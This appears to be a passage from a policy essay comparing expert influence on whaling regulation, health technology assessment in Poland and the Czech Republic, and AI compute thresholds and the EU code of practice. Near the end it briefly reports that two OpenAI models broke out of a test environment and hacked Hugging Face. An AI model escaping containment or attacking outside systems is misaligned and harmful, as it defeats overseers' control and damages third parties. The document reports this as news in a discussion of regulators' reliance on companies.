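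Any country could join the IWC. It had about 15 members for most of its first thirty years, then 23 in 1979, 32 in 1981 and 41 in 1983. Blocking a proposal that needed a three-quarters majority took four votes if all 15 members voted and eleven if all 41 did.

Many of the newcomers had never hunted whales, and Andresen attributes their sudden interest to lobbying by environmental groups. By the end of the 1980s, 13 of them had fallen behind with their fees, and some had never paid. The pro-whaling side recruited too, and Peterson's notes cite documented cases of Japanese pressure on other governments, although campaigners appear to have exaggerated some of their accounts.

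According to Goodman, governments made 29 proposals for a moratorium between 1972 and 1982, and the IWC rejected all but the last. In 1982 it set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. It also promised to review the decision using the best scientific advice and to fully assess whale stocks by 1990.

The Scientific Committee had not advised that a moratorium was necessary. The FAO told the IWC that there seemed to be "no scientific justification for a global moratorium". It added that there could be moral or aesthetic grounds for one, but that these seemed to lie outside the IWC's remit. The 1974 procedure already protected the most depleted stocks.

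Other scientists supported the moratorium. Holt, who had helped bring quantitative analysis into the IWC twenty years earlier, now represented the Seychelles and led a group of five or six scientists with close ties to the environmental movement. They argued that whales should get the benefit of the doubt when nobody knew how many there were. Andresen, a Norwegian who acknowledges the risk of bias, considers the moratorium mainly political, but he credits this group with a large part in it. Like Rowland and Molina in the ozone case, Holt was both a leading expert and a campaigner.

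Whaling countries could have objected to the moratorium and carried on whaling, but American law discouraged them. Two statutes of the 1970s let the government restrict fish imports from countries that undermined the IWC and halve their fishing quotas in American waters. In 1984 the United States agreed not to use these powers against Japan for three years, and Japan promised to withdraw its objection. Japan stopped commercial whaling by 1988.

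### The procedure that governments would not use

The Scientific Committee spent the next eight years designing a better way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It tested five rival methods on simulated whale populations and chose Justin Cooke's, which needed only past catches and estimates from sighting surveys. In the version it proposed, whalers could take nothing from a stock below half its original size. Above that, the share they could take rose steadily, up to one and a half times the highest rate the stock could sustain.

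Suppose that 40,000 whales remain, 75 per cent of the original number, and that hunters could sustainably take at most 2 per cent a year. The permitted share is 1.5 per cent, or 600 whales. If a new survey lowers the estimate to 70 per cent of the original number, the limit falls to about 450 rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The real calculation also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and the limit shrinks each year if countries go too long without a survey. The IWC also made the method more cautious by raising the cut-off from 50 to 54 per cent.

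At its meeting in Kyoto in May 1993, the IWC declined to adopt the finished procedure. Philip Hammond, the British chair of the Scientific Committee, resigned as chair. In his letter, quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he asked what the committee was for if governments treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt". He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, since governments would still have had to decide how to inspect whaling fleets and whether whalers could kill humanely. A reader's letter, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, replied that a minority of whaling nations could hardly expect to run the IWC, and that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations.

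The IWC accepted the procedure a year later but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. Members wanted an inspection scheme in place first, and argued for more than ten years about observers, DNA records and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, but members rejected it by 29 votes to 23. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* records that the talks had reached an impasse by 2006.

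Governments also changed what the scientists worked on. In 1997 they passed a resolution directing the Scientific Committee not to apply the procedure to minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere unless the IWC asked it to. The committee grew from 29 scientists in 1976 to 202 in 2004, and it spent more of its time on matters such as whale watching and collisions with ships. Cetologists kept their access but lost influence over the question they had originally come to answer.

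The moratorium is still in force. At the IWC's meeting in Hobart in the autumn of 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, but the resolution was no longer under consideration by the last day, as Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. Japan, which left the IWC in 2019, still hunts commercially, as do Norway and Iceland. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban the practice, according to Williams (2026), in *Iceland towards ban on whaling*.

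### Whether the public displaced the experts or did what they could not

The case that public concern displaced expert judgement is much stronger for 1993 than for 1982. By 1993 the scientists had agreed on a tested method, and governments set it aside for reasons that had little to do with its quality. In 1982 most scientists probably thought a total ban unnecessary, but they could not agree on what catches to allow instead. Cetologists also had determined opponents who could use every disagreement. Peterson notes that other epistemic communities, including Haas's ozone scientists, kept their influence despite internal disagreements because other groups challenged them less sharply.

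The campaign also shifted the debate from how many whales people could kill without shrinking a stock, which cetologists could estimate, to whether people should kill whales at all, on which they had no special authority. By the 1980s many voters and governments cared more about the second question. A government that thought whaling wrong could accept every figure in the Revised Management Procedure and still vote against using it. If there was a fault, it was in continuing to ask scientists for catch limits that the majority did not intend to use.

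Defenders of the campaign can cite the recovery of whale populations, but the moratorium did little to save humpbacks or blue whales in the Southern Hemisphere from whaling. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) calls the regulation of whaling a tremendous success that brought almost every species out of danger of extinction. Some 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to Antarctic feeding grounds in 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the IWC had protected southern humpbacks since 1963, on scientists' advice and before most people cared. It extended protection to all southern blue whales in 1967, and they remain very rare.

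The moratorium affected the species that whalers were still hunting in 1982, such as minke and sperm whales. Even Andresen, who thinks that moderate catches of some species would have been safe, has no doubt that whalers would have killed considerably more without it. He also doubts that countries would have kept to moderate catches if the IWC had not restrained them. The IWC's early history supports him, since whaling governments ignored advice while whaling was profitable.

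Public concern therefore supplied the enforcement that the experts had lacked, but enforcement did not require a total ban. In 1976 the IWC set a zero quota for one stock, the Bryde's whales of the South Pacific, and the threat of American sanctions discouraged Japan from formally objecting. Japan instead issued permits for "scientific research" so its whalers could keep working. The same threat might have made governments respect the limits that scientists recommended, although the permits show that governments would have looked hard for ways around those limits.

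## Health technology assessment in Central Europe and experts without a willing government

Whale biologists lost influence after the public took an interest in their subject, but experts can also fail to get the policy they want when hardly anyone outside their field is paying attention. From 2011 a group of Czech health experts persuaded their minister to plan an agency that would advise on which treatments public insurance should cover, but in 2014 a new minister set up a small committee instead. A very similar group in Poland had got its agency in 2005. Comparing the two helps show what experts need besides shared beliefs and access to officials.

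### How the assessments work

Health technology assessment weighs the benefits of a drug, device or operation against its cost, and sometimes considers legal and ethical questions. England's agency, NICE, relies heavily on cost, while France's, HAS, concentrates on how well a treatment works.

Analysts often measure the benefit in years of healthy life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. They then calculate

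cost per healthy year gained = extra cost / extra healthy years

In an invented example, the usual treatment for a disease costs €10,000 and gives patients four years at 0.5 of full health, or 2 healthy years. A new drug costs €40,000 and gives them five years at 0.6, or 3 healthy years. The extra healthy year costs €30,000, so a country willing to pay up to €35,000 for each one would cover the drug. But if patients on the new drug live only four and a half years, they gain 0.7 healthy years, at about €43,000 per healthy year, which is over the limit. In either case, an insurer with 1,000 such patients a year would spend an extra €30 million.

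### Why Löblová compared Poland and the Czech Republic

*Three worlds of health technology assessment* (Löblová, 2016) sorts the 28 countries then in the European Union by when they set up an agency for this work. A few, including Sweden and the United Kingdom, did so by the end of the 1990s. Most of Western Europe followed in the 2000s. Of the eleven post-communist members, only Poland, Hungary, Croatia and Latvia had created one, and Latvia merged its agency into another body after two years.

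Her doctoral thesis, *Halted Diffusion* (Löblová, 2016), compares Poland with the Czech Republic to find the reason. Both countries inherited a Soviet-style health system, moved to insurance funding after 1989 and had a strong health ministry. Both also had experts campaigning for an agency. Between 2013 and 2015, she interviewed 32 people in Poland, 34 in the Czech Republic and 11 at the European level, including officials, insurers, doctors, company staff and patient representatives.

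The interviews were anonymous, so other researchers cannot easily check them. Löblová had also worked as a consultant to the drug industry, which she discloses. A more serious problem is that the Poles were recalling events from about ten years earlier, while the Czechs were describing a policy that was still changing. The Poles may have remembered their success as smoother than it was.

### From a shared belief to a minister's desk

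Löblová takes her sequence of steps from Haas and checks each one in both countries.

| Step | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Experts form a community | Around 2002 | Around 2011 |
| They spread their views | Courses for officials and hospital managers | Conferences, talks and courses |
| They gain access | A leading member becomes deputy health minister in 2004 | A leading member becomes adviser to the health minister in 2011 |
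| They convince the minister | Marek Balicki creates an agency in September 2005 | Leoš Heger plans an agency, but the government falls in June 2013 |

She also checks for Haas's four shared elements. Members of both groups thought public money should go only to treatments that work, and perhaps only to those worth their cost. They believed using evidence would distribute money better, agreed analysts could measure a treatment's value, and wanted an institution to make that measurement.

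The Polish group grew out of a government centre for quality in health care. Drug companies paid for some of the centre's assessments through a private foundation, an awkward arrangement for civil servants. The centre's head, Rafał Niżankowski, lost his post in 2001, and several of his staff left to found consultancies. When he returned as deputy minister in 2004, he chaired the working group that drafted the plan for an agency and appointed allies to the group. He was dismissed again that December, but a former employee of his stayed on in the ministry as the group's vice-chair.

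In the Czech Republic, Pavel Vepřek, a long-standing advocate of health reform, had similar access to Heger. The ministry created a council in February 2012 to draft a law and commission guidelines. It first wanted an independent agency, but expected the finance ministry to find it too expensive. It then considered a unit inside a planned insurance office, and later a department of the existing drug regulator. It was still debating the design when the government fell.

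### When the minister stopped needing advice

Unlike Haas, Löblová argues that experts achieve nothing by teaching officials unless they have access to them, through a post or informally. Haas's main condition for influence is uncertainty, which she replaces with officials' demand for advice. Deciding which drugs to pay for is routine work for a health ministry, so the Polish experts succeeded on a subject that officials already understood fairly well.

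The experts proposed an agency as a solution to two problems facing the Polish government. The government had added no innovative drugs to the list of covered medicines for several years, and after Poland joined the European Union in 2004, the European Commission considered legal action over the delays. A Constitutional Court ruling that year also made it urgent to define what insured patients were entitled to.

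In 2007 the Czech Constitutional Court struck down the committee that approved purchases of expensive medical equipment, which left hospitals free to buy scanners and ask insurers to pay for their use. Heger wanted to solve this problem by restoring the committee, but Vepřek persuaded him that an assessment body would be better.

Svatopluk Němeček, who became minister in January 2014, inherited the same problem. He did not object to assessment in principle, but his advisers found a quicker solution. Within three months they had set up a committee to review equipment costing more than 5 million crowns (about €185,000), and insurers had promised to follow its decisions. A few assessment experts joined the committee, but the plan for an agency was abandoned.

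In Löblová's account, the Czech experts had completed every step, including persuasion, and then lost access because the new minister, Němeček, no longer needed them. She has better evidence that they lost access than she has for why. Some had been dismissed or sidelined when the government changed, and others stopped trying because they thought Němeček was uninterested. He may have turned down their advice or never heard most of it.

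Demand is also hard to measure. A researcher who infers demand from a minister's decision to take advice cannot then use it to explain that decision. Löblová avoids this in Poland by citing the court ruling and the Commission's complaints, which came before the decision. In the Czech Republic, the policy problem stayed the same, but the minister's view of how much advice it required changed. That would have been hard to know before he acted.

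### Whose interests an agency threatened

*Who's afraid of institutionalizing health technology assessment (HTA)?* (Löblová, 2017) examines what each Czech group stood to gain or lose. The thesis contains an earlier version of the study.

| Group | Position on an agency | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurers | Against | Might have to pay for treatments they could not afford, and would lose control over decisions |
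| Makers of devices and diagnostic equipment | Mostly against | Expected delays and rules designed for drugs |
| Drug companies | Mild support or no preference | Already faced similar checks |
| Doctors' societies | No clear position | Cared more about treatment in their own fields |
| Patient groups | Mostly no position | Had few staff and more urgent concerns |
| Assessment experts | Strongly in favour | Believed in using evidence, and some hoped for jobs |

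The invented drug illustrates the insurers' objection. Even if an agency told insurers that the drug was good value at €30,000 per healthy year, they would still need the extra €30 million. One insurance official also distrusted the models, saying that people could adjust them to get the results they wanted. In the example, changing the survival estimate by six months reversed the decision.

Interviewees in both countries said that some leading members of the expert groups hoped to run the new agency, and Löblová calls them "aspiring agents". This ambition blurs Haas's distinction between epistemic communities and interest groups, though the members' beliefs may still have been sincere. The Czech group gave up because its political prospects had faded, not because new evidence had undermined its beliefs, but this suggests only that its members were realistic.

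Löblová concludes that opponents' interests hardly mattered, because the minister saw no need for an agency. Culpepper would probably be less sure, because insurers kept most of their control, device makers avoided a demanding new procedure, and the committee kept its detailed reasoning confidential, whereas Heger's ministry had intended to publish the agency's reasoning. There is little sign that insurers or device makers brought this about. But the plan was dropped before there was a bill, so the case cannot show how the experts would have fared against determined opposition.

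The public was hardly involved. Even patient organisations mostly ignored the Czech proposal, and one representative explained that many had only three or four people, who did the work after their day jobs. Poland shows that experts can win a new institution without public concern, although its agency, which had about 60 staff some ten years later, was a small expense compared with sewage works or a replacement for CFCs.

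### Europe, money and party politics

Pressure from the European Union probably helped in Poland, but it cannot alone explain the difference between the countries. According to *Role of health technology assessment in the process of implementation* (2012), seven years after joining, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were all still considered not fully compliant with the Transparency Directive, the European law that sets deadlines for decisions on drug prices and coverage. Only two of the three had created agencies. The Commission's threat of action against Poland came at a useful moment for the experts, so it is best seen as one source of the demand that Löblová describes. The Czechs faced milder pressure. A 2011 directive set up a network of national assessment bodies but imposed no penalty for not having one, and the government could send an official from the ministry or the drug regulator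 instead.

National wealth explains little about which countries had agencies. Portugal had none, although its income per person was about twice Poland's. Poland had its agency before it brought in French experts to train staff. But the Czech ministry gave up on a fully independent body because of the cost.

Party politics is a stronger alternative explanation for why Poland got an agency and the Czech Republic did not. But when a different party took power in Poland in October 2005, a month after Balicki had created the agency, the new minister, Zbigniew Religa, kept it. Löblová attributes this to the experts' arguments, their access to Religa and sympathetic staff in the ministry. The legal form probably helped as well. Balicki had created the agency by ordinance, so Religa would have had to abolish it. Heger's ministry was still preparing legislation, which Němeček could stop by leaving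 the draft unfinished. The Czech Republic might well have had an agency too if Heger had been able to create one by ordinance, or if his government had lasted another year.

### What a failure can reveal

Cross complains that most research on epistemic communities examines single cases, and Löblová adds that these are usually cases in which the experts clearly succeeded. This makes shared beliefs and access look more powerful than they are. Suppose that experts share beliefs and have access to ministers in ten countries, and get their policy in four. A researcher who studies only those four will find shared beliefs and access every time and may conclude that they are enough, even though the experts had both in the six countries where they failed.

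The literature on health technology assessment had the same bias. Many of its authors were campaigning for assessment agencies, and they tended to treat countries without one as late rather than unwilling. A well-known map by a Czech supporter showed every European country except his own with an assessment institution, although about a dozen members of the European Union had no agency. Slovenia and Lithuania also had active experts and no agency, and would make good further tests.

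The Czech case shows that a united group of experts can hold a post close to the minister, convince him and still fail. It is weaker evidence that experts with lasting access would fail, because the Czech experts lost their access before the decision. The failure also does not prove that the government made a mistake when Němeček rejected the proposal, because Löblová found almost no sound research on whether assessment agencies improve health systems.

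Defeat also weakened the Czech group, which stopped holding events for policymakers and more or less dissolved, while the Polish group grew along with the agency and the consulting business around it. Cross expects cohesion to make groups more persuasive, but here the reverse effect, of success on cohesion, seems to have been at least as strong.

### Joint European assessments since 2025

For years, the European Commission was sympathetic to health technology assessment experts, but they gained little more than a series of networks without secure funding. Löblová suggested in 2018 that member governments may have seen no need for the experts' advice, or considered decisions on drug coverage too sensitive to share. The Commission proposed a law that year, and the Union adopted it in 2021 as Regulation 2021/2282.

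The regulation began to apply in January 2025. National assessors now jointly examine how well new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, work compared with existing treatments. Medicines for rare diseases follow in 2028 and other new medicines in 2030. Governments must give the joint reports due consideration, but they still decide what to pay for and at what price. For the invented drug, a joint report could help establish whether patients live for five years or four and a half, but not whether a healthy year is worth €30,000. A Czech minister now receives the clinical evidence without having to ask for it, but the regulation does not require the government to set up an agency to judge value for money.

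## Expert-drafted rules for AI on computing power and general-purpose models

European law now gives health assessors a role whether or not a minister asks for their advice. AI safety specialists have also helped write legal rules, on a subject that worries far more people. A Pew survey in August 2023 found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. But few of them can have had a view on whether governments should start regulating models trained with 10^25 operations or 10^26. Specialists and officials made that choice largely on their own. Specialists also drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

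### Why experts chose computing power

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

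Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, training the Llama model would have taken 10,000 of these chips about 20 weeks. In practice it would have taken longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but they cannot test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to avoid the rules generally makes the model worse. Using compute as the measure also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

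The causal belief behind the thresholds is that more compute reduces a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors usually mean more ability, and more ability means more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is reliable, and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They want governments to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs.

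### From testimony to the executive order

The origins of the American threshold are unusually well documented. On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) suggested using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations", which do not convert neatly into the unit governments later used.

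In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) offered 10^26 operations as one possible trigger. Its writers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They made no definite recommendation and warned that better algorithms would make any fixed threshold less effective over time. On 19 September, Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott made a firmer proposal to another Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he suggested security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier system had used.

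President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October, less than six weeks later. The order used the 10^26 figure and based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting it. His letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

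Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered many of the same subjects, but often in weaker form.

| Alstott's suggestion | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 320,000 A100 chips |
| Require developers to keep models above 10^26 operations secure | Required developers to report how they protected such models |
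| Have independent assessors check these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to share their own test results, with no power to stop a release |
| Screen synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | Made screening a condition of federal research funding |

The documents show that RAND had access and that its ideas reached the order, but they are weaker evidence that RAND caused it. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from seven AI companies in July 2023, so its interest in acting predated Alstott's testimony. The 10^26 figure was also in print by then, and officials could have taken it from any of several people. Like the supervisors who designed the risk weights for bank capital, the experts probably influenced the form of the rule more than the decision to have one.

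### Who paid for the experts

Critics argue that a small network had this access because one foundation funded much of the network. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023), the foundation gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the executive order, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Cruz's letter puts the foundation's gifts to RAND that year at $16 million. It also says that Matheny was one of five trustees overseeing the AI company Anthropic and sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, another of the foundation's grantees, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks.

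Members of the network had already served in government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in early 2021.

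Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024), Open Philanthropy explained a later gift of $2.5 million by citing its high opinion of Matheny's earlier work, including in the White House. The Washington Examiner itself accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's views.

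Cruz's letter overstates the case in places. It wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of it concerns alleged censorship on social media. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before joining RAND, so they would probably have had access without the gifts.

The criticism is still partly valid, because a funder can shape policy without instructing anyone. UNEP's funding had produced marine scientists whom Mediterranean governments could consult, and Open Philanthropy's funding helped produce AI specialists with a particular set of concerns. But UNEP answered to governments, whereas Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, had a stake in a company the policy would affect. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

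It is less clear that the order served Anthropic's interests. The reporting duties applied to the few companies able to pay for such large training runs, not to their smaller rivals. Cruz's argument that the order protected established firms makes more sense as a prediction that reporting would lead to licensing, which large firms can afford more easily. Reporting did not lead to licensing while the order was in force.

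### What one signature removed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them. A separate rule, issued five days before Biden left office, restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that in May the department announced it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

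The government's AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test models, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the 10^26 threshold survived in state law. California's legislature had passed a bill using it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law that kept the threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

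In Poland, the health assessment agency was also based on one minister's order, and it survived a change of government because its supporters still had access to the next minister. The AI specialists had much less access to Trump's White House, and Trump cancelled their rule with a single signature. The European Union's threshold is in a regulation that the Parliament and the member states passed, so no incoming leader can cancel it alone.

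The government's demand for information returned in 2026, but by then the president was listening to other people. In May, Trump was considering an order on advanced models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were prominent among those who lobbied him not to sign. He signed an order in June. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days to assess new models before release, while the final order asked companies for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

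That access is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. Two administrations with very different advisers both wanted to see advanced models early, which suggests the demand did not depend on one network of experts. How much companies had to do depended more on who had access to policymakers. The cut from 90 days to 30 fits the idea of quiet politics, although the administration's general dislike of regulation could also explain it.

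### A weakening link between compute and risk

Specialists disagree about the threshold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the research. Some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, others want to combine them with measures that track risk more closely, and others reject them. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a critique of compute thresholds a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

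Part of the problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the American threshold and only just above the European one. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

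Models can also use more computing power when they answer a question, for example by reasoning at length or producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this use of computing power. It also lists ways for a developer to build a leading model while staying under the thresholds, such as further training a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that people can already do harm with models far below the thresholds, though it accepts that limits on computing power can restrict the scale of some attacks.

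*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects on more political grounds, arguing that once a rule defines dangerous AI by its training compute, officials concentrate on what they can audit in a data centre and neglect how people use the systems. Something similar happened in whaling, where regulators set catch limits in blue whale units, based on how much oil each species yielded. Catches were easy to count this way, but the limits left blue whales unprotected. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the whaling limit set how many whales crews could kill, while a compute threshold only determines which models get a closer look.

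Heim and Koessler expect the link to weaken gradually and think regulators should adjust the threshold or add other measures, such as how many people use a model. It is not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips and growing budgets are a reason to raise it, because more models cross it if it stays fixed. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which takes the largest models from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months.

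The European Commission can change the EU figure without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a strength and suggests that governments regularly convene experts to revise such limits. The ozone treaty had a similar arrangement, but its experts could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and knew fairly well how much was too much. AI researchers can count operations precisely, but they have no comparable estimate of how much compute is dangerous.

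### How independent experts wrote the European code

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act says little about how to do this, and the Commission left the details to a code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply.

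The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. The experts chaired four working groups and produced three drafts between autumn 2024 and March 2025. They also met members of the European Parliament and national government representatives. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

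The drafters included some of the people who had developed the American threshold. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Other chairs specialized in copyright law and technology policy, so the 13 were not a single epistemic community. They resembled the Delors Committee more than the ozone scientists, because legislators had already set the goal and officials had chosen the experts to work out how to reach it.

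IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups mostly found the drafts too restrictive, while campaigners and safety advocates thought the experts gave in too often to technology companies. One dispute was over the third draft, which moved threats to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a second list that companies only had to consider. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, was among the legislators who pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken it.

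Comparing the drafts line by line with what each group had asked for, as researchers later did for the Basel Committee, would test the code's balance better than counting complaints. Companies and campaigners may have started from very different positions, so equal numbers of complaints would not show that the code was balanced. The change to the risk list, for example, went against campaigners, but it may also reflect the drafters' own concerns, since many researchers on catastrophic risk had always worried more about weapons than about discrimination.

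### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a company must write a framework for managing the risks and apply it. It must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, add safeguards if it is not, and send the Commission a report on the model.

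The company sets its own acceptable level of risk, although it has to justify the choice. *Beyond Training* cites a legal critique that the Act leaves private companies to define critical risks. This puts regulators in much the same position as bank supervisors under Basel II, who had to judge models that the banks had built and understood better. The code requires outside evaluators in many cases, which should help if the evaluators get enough access.

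Some requirements are so general that the European Commission has published advice on what they mean. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who must manage risk inside a company. Companies must assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the system works. They must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and promote "a healthy risk culture". The study focuses on the four jobs, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and includes a checklist. Experts therefore continue to shape the rules after their adoption, in documents that even fewer people read than the code.

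Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show by other means that it does.

### Enforcement in late 2026

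The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

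The office used its powers quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, had found the office very cooperative until then, and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects them to have prepared.

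But the office's unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to check claims made by some of the world's richest companies about systems that change every few months.

They also depend on those companies for information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

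## Whether experts could carry structural AI risks without broad public concern

The European Union's code of practice mostly covers harm that a particular model could do, such as helping someone build a weapon. But if AI lets firms and governments operate without people, the public may slowly lose influence over both. This could happen even if every model works as intended and nobody breaks a rule, so a company could follow the code perfectly and still contribute to it.

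### What makes a risk structural

People who worked on AI policy in the 2010s usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, taken by a malicious user or a careless engineer. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which people make decisions. A risk is structural to the extent that it would be much the same if any one person had behaved better. They compared such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

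Railways are a historical example of structural risk. According to one account of the First World War, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made a wider war more likely. The trains ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

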